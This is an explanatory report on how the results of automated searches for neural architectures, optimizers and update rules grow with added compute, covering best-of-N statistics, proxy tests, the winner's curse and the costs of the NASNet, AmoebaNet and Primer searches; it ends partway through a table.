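# Returns to Added Compute in Automated Search for Learning Algorithms

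## What does an automated search for learning algorithms spend compute on?

Automated search for learning algorithms uses computers to design parts of the procedure by which machine-learning models learn. People normally do this by hand, choosing the layout of a neural network, the rule that adjusts it during training and the quantity that training should minimise. In an automated search, a program proposes many variants of one of these parts, tests each one and keeps those that do well. The idea is decades old, but it grew into a busy field only after Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a search on 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once. In the newest searches, a language model writes the variants. *Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such work at Meta, where one complete run for a language model takes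 thousands of GPU-hours. Most of that compute goes into training models to find out how well they train.

### Training runs and the loop around them

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. A training run sets those numbers. The computer feeds the network a batch of examples, measures the error with a loss function, and works out the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Then it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and starts again with the next batch, often many thousands of times. In its plainest form the shift is

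θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇f(θₜ)

where θ stands for the weights, f for the loss, ∇f for its gradient and α for the size of the step.

Before training starts, somebody has to make several choices, including the architecture and the optimizer. The architecture is the layout of the network, meaning which operations it applies to the data, in what order, and how large each layer is. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Practitioners seldom use the plain formula above. AdamW, a standard choice for large models, keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) writes a slightly simplified AdamW as nine short lines of code, which is short enough for a computer to edit at random. "Update rule" is a wider term for any formula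 or network that turns gradients or other experience into changes in a model's weights, including the rules for agents that learn a game by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

An automated search wraps a second loop around the training run. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the pair as an inner loop, which adjusts the model's weights, and an outer loop, which adjusts the settings of the training procedure. If ω stands for those settings, the outer loop looks for

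ω* = argmin over ω of L_test(θ*(ω)), where θ*(ω) = argmin over θ of L_train(θ; ω)

The goal is to find the ω that makes a trained model perform best on data it has not trained on. This takes a lot of compute because evaluating the outer objective at even one ω requires running the inner training loop, or at least part of it.

A candidate is whatever the search is testing at a given moment, such as an architecture, optimizer, loss function or update rule. The search space is the set of all candidates the search could propose, and a fitness evaluation is the test that scores a candidate. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gives pseudo-code for one. Its candidates are whole learning algorithms, each a small program with three parts named Setup, Predict and Learn. The evaluation runs Setup once, then runs Predict and Learn in turn on each training example, and finally runs only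 Predict on a separate set of validation examples. The average error on the validation examples gives the result for one task, and the candidate's score is the median result over several tasks.

The simplest way to score a candidate is to train it fully and then validate it. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) points out that this takes so much compute that it limits how many candidates a search can evaluate.

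### Three ways to run the outer loop

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, between 100 and 1,000 of them in most of the AutoML-Zero experiments. Each cycle removes the oldest member, draws ten others at random, copies the best of the ten and makes a random change to the copy. The change may insert or delete an instruction, rewrite one of the program's three parts completely, or replace a single argument. The search then tests the new candidate and adds it to the population. A generation is a round of making new candidates from the best earlier ones, and here it can produce as few as one. Real and colleagues start from empty programs, whereas Chen and colleagues fill the starting population with copies of AdamW so that their search begins from an algorithm that already works. Nearly all the compute goes to testing, because copying and changing a few lines of code takes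 very little.

Zoph and Le replaced random mutation with a proposer that learns. Their controller is a small recurrent network, a kind of network that produces its output one item at a time, and it writes out an architecture as a string of choices: for each layer a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7, a width from the same list, a number of filters, and so on. A cycle begins when the controller samples such a string. The computer builds the network that the string describes, the "child network", trains it for 50 passes over 45,000 small images and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others. That accuracy (cubed, as it happens) becomes the reward R in a standard reinforcement-learning update. For a batch of m architectures the controller's own weights move in the direction

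(1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | earlier choices) · (Rₖ − b)

where aₜ is the t-th choice in the string and b is a moving average of earlier accuracies. Choices that appeared in better-than-average networks become more likely next time, and the rest become less likely. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 child networks this way.

Both methods treat a training run as a sealed box that returns a score. Gradient-based meta-learning opens the box. It applies when the update rule itself contains adjustable numbers, φ, because the computer can then calculate how a small change in φ would have altered the course of training. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, wrote the weight change as

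θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + gₜ(∇f(θₜ), φ)

with a small recurrent network g in the place of the hand-written formula. In one cycle, g trains a model for 20 steps on a sampled problem. The computer adds up the losses along the way, traces that sum back through all 20 steps to φ, and adjusts φ so that the sum would have been smaller. Training an update rule like this is meta-training.

Ordinary training runs last far longer than 20 steps. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers cut the run into short windows to keep the gradients from exploding or vanishing, which biases the result. The method has still scaled. At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of agents in parallel, each in its own environment and all under one shared rule, and used their combined performance to work out how to change the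 rule. Such a search adjusts one rule bit by bit rather than testing separate candidates, and it spends compute on a stretch of training for each adjustment and on computing gradients back through that stretch.

### Candidates times cost per test

For a search that does test separate candidates, the accounts are short:

search compute = number of candidates tested × average cost of a test + cost of proposing them

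Suppose a laboratory wants a better optimizer and tests 1,000 candidates, each by training a small model for half an hour on one chip. The tests take 500 chip-hours. If generating each candidate takes ten seconds of chip time, that adds less than three hours. With twice the budget, the laboratory could either test 2,000 candidates or train each of the original 1,000 for a full hour, which would give more reliable scores. It could also cut each test to three minutes and fit 10,000 candidates into the original 500 hours. Generating the candidates would then take 28 hours, which is no longer negligible, and a three-minute run may not predict well how an optimizer behaves over a month of training.

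*Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched for a variant that needs less compute than the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It tested about 25,000 candidates for an average of 1.1 hours each on Google's TPUv2 chips. The number of candidates times the average time per candidate is 27,500 hours, or 1,145.8 days, which matches the total the paper reports.

Each factor is easy to get wrong. The formula should count only the candidates that a search trains. Chen and colleagues' program generated 200,000 to 300,000 candidates in each search but trained only 20,000 to 30,000, because it detected that most of the rest duplicated programs it had already scored. The compute per test has caused a bigger mistake. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) reports that a widely read 2019 estimate of the energy used by an earlier Transformer search was nearly 100 times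 too high, and traces the gap to the small stand-in task used to test candidates in that search.

Papers also leave out some of the compute that a search uses. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) asks for end-to-end figures. If a team runs k searches and picks the best of the k results in a final round of validation, the total is k × (T_search + T_valid), and a team that also needs a finished model must add the time for the last training run. If the invented laboratory had run its search four times and spent 20 chip-hours validating each winner, its total would be 2,080 chip-hours, not 500. Lindauer and Hutter would also count any tuning of the search's own settings on a new dataset.

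GPU-days are an imprecise measure of compute because they count how long graphics processors run, regardless of how fast they are. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) compare their search, which used 500 Nvidia P100 chips for four days, with the 2016 search, which used 800 K40 chips for 28 days. Their search took 2,000 GPU-days instead of 22,400, a factor of eleven, but because the P100 is faster, they estimate the efficiency gain at roughly a factor of seven. Equal figures can also mislead. In *One-Shot Neural Architecture Search via Compressive Sensing* (2019), the new method and the random search it was compared with both took 0.25 GPU-days, but the random search ran on a more powerful GPU.

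Counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications, allows comparisons between searches run on different chips, though Lindauer and Hutter warn that the count does not always track running time. Another option is to count tests, the measure preferred in *A Hardware-Aware Framework for Accelerating Neural Architecture Search Across Modalities* (2022) as more universal. This works within one kind of search, but the compute per test can differ greatly between kinds. That paper's 2,000 tests took about 9.5 GPU-hours because each only measured a piece of a larger network, while 2,000 of Primer's tests would have taken 2,200 TPU-hours.

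### What counts as a return

The returns of a search are what it yields for the compute it uses. Researchers measure this yield in three ways, which can give very different results.

The gain on the search task is the improvement in the score that the search was optimizing. It is the easiest gain to plot, using a best-so-far curve, which shows the best score found up to each point against the search compute used. Because this curve never falls, it tends to make progress look better than it is, and percentages can make the gain look larger still. In one of Peng and colleagues' experiments, the search edits the loss function used to train a small language model to write code. The best gain on the search task was 32%, which means the model solved 15 of 408 tasks, up from about 11 with the starting version.

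The gain that matters is on the target task, the large training run for which people want the algorithm, but the search scores candidates on a much smaller proxy task. Chen and colleagues' proxy tests took up to 20 minutes on one chip, while their target runs could be more than 10,000 times larger. To see whether progress carried over, they also scored the best programs on a task about 500 times the size of the proxy. In one search, the score on this larger task began to fall after about 15% of the run, while the proxy score kept rising. In another, this happened only at about 90%. Beyond such a point, added compute still improves the proxy score but has negative returns on the target task.

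The gains from Peng and colleagues' loss functions shrank similarly, with the best falling from 32% on the search task to 6.6% with a model twice the size. On 632 coding problems not used in the selection, the best candidate solved 23.10%, slightly below the unedited version's average of 23.26%. Andrychowicz and colleagues' learned optimizer still beat hand-designed rivals on a network with twice as many hidden units as the one in its meta-training. But it failed, even without a change in network size, when they replaced the activation function, the simple curve that each unit applies to its input. However, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues searched on tiny images and found a building block that then set a record, among published work, on the much larger ImageNet collection.

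The last measure is based on compute rather than scores. It divides the training compute that a new algorithm saves by the compute S used to search for it. If the algorithm reaches a given quality with 1/b of the usual training compute, it saves C(1 − 1/b) on a training run that would have used C. For Primer, S was about 2.14 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The comparison run, a Transformer with 1.9 billion weights, used C = 2.96 × 10²² FLOPs. Primer needed a third of that for the same quality, so b = 3 and the saving is 9.24 times the search compute. The search breaks even when C = S/(1 − 1/b), which here is about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or roughly a ninth of the comparison run.

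This ratio depends on what is counted. For carbon emissions, So and colleagues find a return of only 4.7 from the same search and training run, partly because the two took place in data centres with different electricity supplies. The search is done only once, so every later run with Primer adds to the saving, and larger runs add more. But to confirm the saving, So and colleagues also had to train a Transformer for comparison, which used about 14 times as much compute as the whole search. The 9.24 is therefore a return for the next team that trains with Primer.

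## How should the best result grow with the number of candidates tested?

Primer's ninefold return is the result for a single search budget. Doubling that budget might have found a much better architecture or almost the same one, depending on how the best result grows with N, the number of candidates tested. Random search is the easiest case to work out. It draws candidates independently and keeps the best, so its returns depend only on how scores are distributed in the search space.

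### Independent draws from a bell curve

Suppose first that the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. About one candidate in six scores more than one standard deviation above the mean, and about one in 740 scores more than three above it.

Let Φ(x) be the share of candidates that score below x. The best of N falls below x only if all N candidates do, and for independent draws the chance of that is

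P(best of N < x) = Φ(x)^N

Averaging over all the values that the best score could take gives its expected value,

E_N = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version, which also covers the second best, the third best and so on. The integral has no exact solution, but a computer can evaluate it, and Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a shortcut that works for N from 2 to 100 million:

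E_N ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

| Candidates tested | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 0.53 |

The best of N candidates scores near the level that only one in N exceeds. If scores follow a bell curve, the fraction more than x standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), and setting this equal to 1/N gives x ≈ √(2 ln N). *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists this expression as an upper bound. It is too high for small searches (3.03 instead of 2.51 at N = 100), but it explains the diminishing returns, because the best score grows only with the square root of the logarithm of N. A search that has already tested 10,000 candidates must test about a million in total to gain one more standard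 deviation.

These are averages, and the results of single searches vary around them. The standard deviation of the best score is 0.43 for N = 100 and 0.30 for N = 10,000, according to a second formula from Balakrishnan's team. If one team draws 100 candidates and another draws 1,000 from the same space, each of the 1,100 is equally likely to be the best, so the smaller search finds the better candidate one time in eleven. Running each search once is therefore a poor way to measure returns.

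### Ceilings, heavy tails and fitted curves

Real scores need not follow a bell curve. Under the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem, the distribution of the best of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, can approach only three shapes. One arises from bell-curve scores, another from scores with a heavy upper tail, and the third from scores with a hard ceiling.

When scores have a heavy tail, a few candidates are many times better than the rest. If the share of candidates scoring above x falls like x^(−a), the best score among N candidates grows like N^(1/a). For a = 3, every tenfold increase in N multiplies the best score by about 2.15, so each tenfold increase adds more than the last, although the gain per additional candidate still shrinks.

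Ceilings are common in machine learning, since accuracy cannot pass 100% and some error is usually unavoidable. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) works out this case for hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as the step size. Near the best settings, loss rises as the square of the distance from them. If γ independent settings matter, the share of candidates whose loss lies within a gap g of the best possible loss is proportional to g^(γ/2), so the gap left after N draws shrinks like N^(−2/γ). Halving the gap takes twice as many candidates when γ = 2, eight times as many when γ = 6 and 32 times as many when γ = 10.

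To check the theory, they trained 1,024 models with randomly drawn settings in each of three setups: a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier. With an allowance for random variation between runs, the predicted curve closely fitted the best 34% to 57% of settings. This is good evidence for the theory when tuning numbers, but weaker evidence when inventing algorithms, because the theory assumes that performance changes smoothly, and changing one line of an optimizer's code can make the optimizer fail completely.

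Searches that learn from earlier tests do not draw independently, so researchers usually fit a curve to their results instead of deriving one. A common choice is the saturating power law,

Q(b) = Q∞ − A(b + b₀)^(−α)

where b is the budget, Q∞ the plateau, A the scale of the remaining gains, α the speed at which they disappear and b₀ an offset. Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From Search to Research*, fitted it to language models that spent up to ten rounds improving stock-trading signals. They measured quality by the Sharpe ratio, a signal's average return divided by its volatility. The fit explained 92.7% of the variation, with α = 0.020. But its plateau for an average model is a ratio of about 26, ten times the highest value any model reached, and a logarithmic curve with no plateau at all fitted equally well. The gains per round clearly fell, but ten rounds were too few to show where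 they would end.

In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve with a ceiling to the early part of long runs by AI agents on 71 research and engineering tasks. In this curve, doubling the compute multiplies the odds q/(1 − q) by a constant, where q is the score as a fraction of the maximum. Its predictions of later average scores had a typical error of 2.31 points, compared with 3.10 for assuming that scores would stop rising. Between the first and last intervals, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9, while the share of models still improving on a task fell from 83% to 48%. The average can therefore keep rising smoothly even when many runs have stalled. A rule for stopping stalled runs saved about a third of the running time and lowered the score by only 2% to 3%.

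A flat curve may also reflect a weakness in the searcher rather than a limit of the search space. In *ResearchGym* (2026), gains by AI research agents typically levelled off after about nine hours, as the agents lost track of their earlier work and used more compute on retries and near-identical experiments. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built an agent to avoid several such bottlenecks and ran it on 30 data-science competitions. It kept improving after 24 hours, but tripling the time to 72 hours only raised its average position from ahead of about 81.5% of entrants to ahead of about 83.1%.

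### Rare successes and partial improvements

In some search spaces most candidates do not work at all, and the average score tells us little. What matters then is the density p, the share of candidates good enough to count as a success. The chance that N independent draws include at least one success is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each draw succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N draws is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, use this formula for repeated attempts by a language model, and it applies equally to a random search. After N draws, one more adds p(1 − p)^N to the chance of at least one success. To keep the risk of complete failure below δ, a search needs about ln(1/δ)/p draws.

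With a density of one in 1,000, 100 draws have a 9.5% chance of at least one success, and 200 draws have an 18% chance. Doubling the budget nearly doubles the chance, so returns hardly diminish at this stage. They diminish noticeably only once N passes 1/p, which is 1,000 here. The chance is 63% at 1,000 draws and about 95% at 3,000, and the next 3,000 draws add less than five percentage points.

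The best-so-far curve is flat until the first success, which makes it hard to decide when to give up. Suppose a team initially thinks it equally likely that one candidate in 1,000 succeeds and that none do. After 3,000 failures, it should put the chance that the space contains any success at about 5%. Successes can also be far rarer than one in 1,000, as Real and colleagues found when they measured their density in AutoML-Zero's space of programs.

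Evolution can find good algorithms even when they have low density in the search space, because it keeps partial improvements. Suppose a good algorithm needs four specific changes, and a random edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. If all four have to come at once, the search needs about 10¹² tries on average. If the search can keep each change as it finds it, but has to find them in a fixed order, each takes about 1,000 tries, for a total of about 4,000. At half an hour per try, that is 2,000 chip-hours instead of 57 million chip-years. If the changes can come in any order, the average total falls to about 2,080 tries, because any of the four will do at the start.

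All of this depends on the score rising after every step. If the first change does nothing without the second, and the third does nothing without the fourth, the search must find both changes in each pair at once. If each pair has a 1 in a million chance per try, finding one and then the other takes about 2 million tries on average. A change that lowers the score until the second change is added is even harder to build on, because a search that keeps only the best candidate will discard it.

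Partial improvements change the shape of the returns as well as the total. As long as each step is as easy to find as the last, progress is steady at one step per 1,000 tests. Returns diminish when useful changes become rarer or too small for the test to detect. The steps must also come one after another, which limits how much parallel testing can help.

### Cheap tests and lucky winners

So far each test has revealed a candidate's true quality. A proxy reveals it only in part. If proxy scores and true scores both follow bell curves and have correlation r, a candidate that is z standard deviations above average on the proxy is, on average, r × z above average in truth. Choosing the best of N by proxy therefore brings an expected true gain of

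r × E_N

With 10,000 units of compute, a search could run 100 full tests at 100 units each, for an expected gain of 2.51, or 10,000 proxy tests at 1 unit each, for an expected gain of 3.85r. Proxy tests give the larger expected gain only if r exceeds 2.51/3.85, or about 0.65. Their expected gain is 3.1 at r = 0.8 and 1.9 at r = 0.5.

The correlation the proxy needs rises with the budget. A budget of 1,000 units allows either ten full tests or 1,000 proxy tests, and a correlation of 0.47 is enough. With a million units, the proxy needs 0.79. Since E_N flattens out, a large search benefits less from extra candidates and is hurt more by judging them badly.

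Using both kinds of test is often better than using only one. The laboratory could use half of its 10,000 units for 5,000 proxy tests and the other half for full tests of the 50 best candidates. Even with r = 0.5, the expected true gain is then about 3.3, well above the gain from either kind of test alone.

The formula also overstates the value of proxies, because it implies that more searching always brings some true gain as long as r is positive. In one of Chen and colleagues' searches, the score on the larger task soon began to fall. A proxy can rank ordinary candidates well but fail among those with the highest proxy scores, because some of them score well through features that help only on the small task.

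Random noise causes a related problem even in a full test. Training the same candidate twice gives two different scores, because the starting weights and the order of the data vary. When Lourie and colleagues retrained an image classifier 128 times with fixed settings, its error rate had a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points. With that much noise, the luckiest of 1,000 equally good candidates would look about 0.39 points better than average.

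Statisticians call this the winner's curse: the candidate with the best measured score is probably good, but probably also lucky, so its score overstates its quality. Let τ be the standard deviation of true quality and σ that of the noise. The expected share of the winner's measured lead that is real is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose the candidates' true accuracies and the test noise both have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The best-scoring of 100 candidates then seems to lead the average by 1.8 points but really leads by 0.9. The best-scoring of 1,000 seems to lead by 2.3 points but really leads by 1.15. The larger search finds a better candidate but also exaggerates its lead by more. Testing 250 candidates four times each and averaging their scores would be slightly better, raising the expected true lead to 1.26 points with the same 1,000 tests.

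Finance has a standard correction for the luck involved in picking the best of many candidates. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) calculates the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless trading strategies would reach by luck, and requires a strategy to beat that figure rather than zero. After 545 trials, with 139 days of test data, the threshold for one strategy was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, far above any the study had measured. The calculation assumes independent trials. *VST* (2026), which selected from 852 trading portfolios, points out that the results of similar portfolios are correlated, so the formula sets the threshold too high. It should also be too high for algorithms descended from one parent and scored on the same validation examples.

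Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite an experiment with earlier research agents in which choosing the final solution by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gap must be luck, because the experiment chose winners by the same test scores it reported. Their own agent uses one hidden set of examples to guide the search and another to pick the final solution. They conclude that what earlier work had taken for overfitting in long searches was mostly noise in the evaluation. Scoring the winner on fresh data removes the bias from its reported score, but it cannot recover a better candidate that the search discarded after an unlucky run.

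### When falling returns still pay

How many candidates a search should test depends on how much training will use the algorithm it finds. Suppose each test uses 1 unit of compute, that training would use 1,000,000 units with the current algorithm, and each standard deviation of improvement over the current algorithm saves 1% of the training compute. A random search that tests N candidates accurately then uses N units and saves an average of 10,000 × E_N units, where E_N is the expected improvement of the best candidate, in standard deviations.

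At about 2,700 tests, the search saves 35,200 units of compute, 13 times what it uses, and one more test would save only as much as it uses. Going on to 10,000 candidates would use another 7,300 units to save about 3,300 more. If the later training were ten times as large, the search should continue to about 23,500 candidates. The algorithm's saving would rise only from 3.5% to 4.1%, but that small improvement would save a lot of compute over ten million units of training.

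Real searches have had similar returns. The search that produced the Evolved Transformer in 2018 used 7.5 megawatt-hours and emitted 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Google then used the architecture in Meena, a language model whose training took 232 megawatt-hours. The paper estimates that this one use saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search emitted. That estimate may be too high, since the paper also reports that the architecture needed only 25% less energy than the original Transformer in a translation test. If it reduced the energy for training Meena by the same percentage, it saved about 32 tonnes, or 10 times the search's emissions.

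A later search can find a better model with less compute. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that, at equal quality, the Evolved Transformer is about 1.3 times faster than the original Transformer and Primer is 4.2 times faster. Primer's search took about 16% fewer chip-days than the Evolved Transformer's 1,360, on the same type of chip. The curves above apply when a search draws more candidates from the same space and evaluates them with the same test. Changing the space or the test can matter more than increasing N.

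## What did architecture searches costing thousands of GPU-days gain?

From 2016 to 2018, researchers at Google Brain ran a series of very large architecture searches. All of them scored candidates on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The final test uses 10,000 of these photographs, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points in error means ten photographs.

### Zoph and Le's 3.65%

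Zoph and Le trained 12,800 architectures and reported an error of 3.65%. The most similar hand-designed network, a version of DenseNet, had 3.74%, a difference of nine photographs. The search itself found a 39-layer network with 7.1 million weights and an error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le reached 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer by hand, which raised the number of weights to 37.4 million. At equal size, the search had not caught up with human designers. A hand-designed DenseNet with 7.0 million weights had an error of 4.10%, and another variant with 25.6 million had 3.46%.

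The error depended heavily on what the controller was allowed to choose. When it chose only filters and connections, the best network had an error of 5.50%. When it also chose strides, the distance a filter moves between positions, the search space grew and the error rose to 6.01%. Zoph and Le reached the 4.47% after fixing the positions of two pooling layers, which shrink the image, and having the controller design blocks of three layers at a time.

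The method did better on text, where the controller designed a recurrent cell, the small formula that a recurrent network repeats at every word. The controller could test 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells. Researchers score such networks by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between. The new cell reached 64.0 with 25 million weights, while the best earlier network had 66.0 with 24 million and ran less than half as fast.

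The image search is usually said to have used 22,400 GPU-days. A footnote by Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues gives the same number in GPU-hours, which understates the compute by a factor of 24. The length of the search is uncertain too, because a 2023 survey, also titled *Neural Architecture Search*, gives two weeks instead of 28 days, which would halve the total.

### Larger populations and longer training

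Real, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, gave their search much less guidance. The search started from single-layer networks without convolutions (the sliding filters that image networks rely on) and set no limit on depth. A typical run kept a population of 1,000 networks on 250 machines. Each new network inherited whichever of its parent's weights still fitted, so training could accumulate over many generations.

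Five runs ended with an average error of 5.9%, and the best network had an error of 5.4%. An average run used 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. A run that used the same compute but no inherited weights ended at 7.8%. A control that picked parents at random ended at 12.7%, but it used only about 1/450 as many FLOPs, because most of the networks it produced were tiny.

Every population eventually stopped improving, but larger populations ended with higher accuracy. Real, Moore and colleagues explain that in a very small population, a network that is better than every network one mutation away keeps beating its own children, so the search never gets two mutations away. The team normally used one machine for every four members and gave all populations the same running time, so larger populations also used more compute. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of population size from that of compute.

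Training each candidate for longer also raised accuracy in this search, even though it left time for fewer candidates. Longer training gave a better test of each candidate. Part of the gain, though, came from the final network being better trained, because networks inherited training from earlier candidates.

When the team temporarily made five mutations at a time instead of one, eight of ten stalled populations slowly escaped their plateaus. Resetting every network's weights three times also tended to help, because it removed the advantage that mediocre architectures had gained by training for longer.

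### Searching for a cell

Zoph and Le's controller described every layer separately. In the simplest version of their search space, each layer has 64 possible combinations of filter height, width and number, and any two layers may or may not be connected. That allows about 5 × 10⁵⁸ networks with 15 layers and 2 × 10⁹³ with 20.

Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues instead searched for a cell, a small building block that the network repeats many times. They fixed the overall layout by hand, with stacks of identical "normal cells" separated by "reduction cells" that halve the height and width of the image. The controller designed only these two kinds of cell. Each cell has five steps, and at each step the controller picks two inputs, one of 13 operations for each, and one of two ways to combine the results. This gives about 5 × 10³⁶ possible descriptions of the pair, many of them duplicates, and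 the number doesn't depend on how many cells the final network has.

The search tested 20,000 candidates, a negligible share of either space, so better coverage cannot explain why the cells helped. One advantage was that each test took less compute. The search could test a cell in a shallow network, trained for 20 passes over the data instead of the earlier search's 50, and stack more copies of the cell later. The average test fell from 42 GPU-hours to 2.4, partly because the chips were faster, so the total fell to about 2,000 GPU-days even though the number of candidates rose by more than half. (The paper's appendix lists 450 GPUs rather than 500, which would make the total 1,800.) The team then trained the best 250 candidates fully, which the reported four-day search time does not seem to include.

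The cell space probably also had a higher proportion of good candidates. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues chose the 13 operations because they were common in successful networks, and borrowed repeated blocks from human-designed networks. They called random search in this space a difficult baseline to beat, although their controller still found a network more than one percentage point better.

On CIFAR-10, the resulting network, NASNet-A, was about as accurate as the best human designs. With 3.3 million weights, it had an error of 3.41%, compared with 3.55% for a hand-designed Shake-Shake network with 2.9 million. Among large networks, Shake-Shake had the lower error, at 2.86% compared with 2.97%. When both used cutout, which hides random patches of the training images, NASNet-A had the lower error, at 2.40% compared with 2.56%.

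The cell's gains were clearer on ImageNet, the larger collection, than on CIFAR-10, where the search was run, perhaps because the best networks already classified 97% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and had little room to improve. On ImageNet, NASNet-A equalled the 82.7% accuracy of SENet, the best hand-designed network, with 44% fewer operations per image. A version small enough for phones reached 74.0%, about three points more than hand-designed networks that needed similar computation. A new training technique, ScheduledDropPath, also contributed, but by a later estimate it added only 0.3 points to the ImageNet accuracy.

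### Three methods with equal budgets

That estimate comes from Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, who ran the best controlled comparison of the period. They searched for NASNet-style cells with evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, running each method five times. Each run tested 20,000 candidates, which took 450 GPUs about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. The 15 runs together took around 47,000 GPU-days, about twice the figure usually given for Zoph and Le's search.

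Evolution found good networks soonest, reaching half the maximum accuracy in roughly half the time reinforcement learning needed. But the two methods ended at similar accuracies, apparently close to a shared limit, and both beat random search. Because such different methods levelled off at about the same point, the limit probably came from the search space or the test rather than from either method. The evolved networks needed fewer operations per image than those found by reinforcement learning.

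In smaller experiments with five combinations of dataset and search space, evolution was ahead after 5,000 candidates every time, most clearly in the largest space. The choice of search method seems to matter most when the budget is small relative to the search space.

The best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, had an error of 3.34% on CIFAR-10 with 3.2 million weights, 0.07 points lower than NASNet-A. This is barely a difference, because AmoebaNet-A's average varied by about 0.06 points. On ImageNet, it reached 82.8% accuracy at about the same size as NASNet-A. A version with 469 million weights reached 83.9%, but that gain came from the larger network, not from more searching.

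This version of evolution also partly protects against the winner's curse. If a search always removes the worst member, a network with one lucky score can survive for the whole run and leave many descendants. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues removed the oldest member instead, so an architecture survives only if copies of it keep scoring well when they are trained again. In simulations with noisy scores, removal by age was never worse than removal by score, and its advantage grew as the problem got harder.

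### Reading the costs together

| Search | Compute for one search | Candidates tested | GPU-hours per candidate | CIFAR-10 error | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 22,400 GPU-days (K40 chips) | 12,800 | 42 | 4.47% (3.65% after widening by hand) | 7.1 million (37.4 million) |
| Real, Moore and colleagues | 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs on average | not reported | not reported | 5.4% (best of five runs) | 5.4 million |
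| Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (NASNet-A) | 2,000 GPU-days (P100 chips) | 20,000 | 2.4 | 3.41% | 3.3 million |
| Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (AmoebaNet-A) | 3,150 GPU-days (K40 chips) | 20,000 | 3.8 | 3.34% | 3.2 million |

The searches in the table differ in search space, test, chips and final training as well as compute, so the table cannot show how returns change with compute. For example, AmoebaNet-A's final training ran for 600 passes over the data and used ScheduledDropPath, which did not exist when Zoph and Le ran their search. The better results of the searches that used less compute are therefore not evidence that using less compute improves a search.

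The last two rows are the most comparable, since both searches tested 20,000 cells from nearly the same space. The AmoebaNet search took 58% more GPU-days than the NASNet search, but it ran on K40s rather than P100s. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues note that a P100 can be twice as fast as a K40, so the AmoebaNet search may have used less computation.

The biggest improvement in the table came with the new search space and a test that took less compute. NASNet's error was about a quarter lower than that of the 2016 search, with less than half the weights and a tenth of the GPU-days. Switching from reinforcement learning to evolution in the same space then lowered the error by 0.07 points. All these searches predate methods such as ENAS and DARTS, which greatly reduced the compute needed for testing. We can't tell from any of them how much the search would have found with a tenth of its compute,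 or with ten times as much.

### A space where the best answer is known

To measure that, researchers need to repeat searches many times in a space whose best architecture they know. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) made this possible with *NAS-Bench-101*, for which they trained every architecture in a small space. Each cell has at most five internal operations, of three types, and at most nine connections, which leaves about 423,000 different architectures. They trained each architecture three times at each of four training lengths, more than five million runs in all, using over 100 years of TPU time. Instead of training a candidate, a search can now look up its score in milliseconds.

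The best architecture averages 94.32% test accuracy. A cell modelled on ResNet, a standard human design, averages 93.12%, so even a perfect search could improve on it by only 1.20 points. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning-based Neural Architecture Search* (2024) reports how much of this gain simple searches achieve, including a local search that makes small changes to a good architecture and keeps those that help.

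| Architectures tested | Random search | Distance from the best | Local search | Distance from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.56% | 0.76 | 93.85% | 0.47 |
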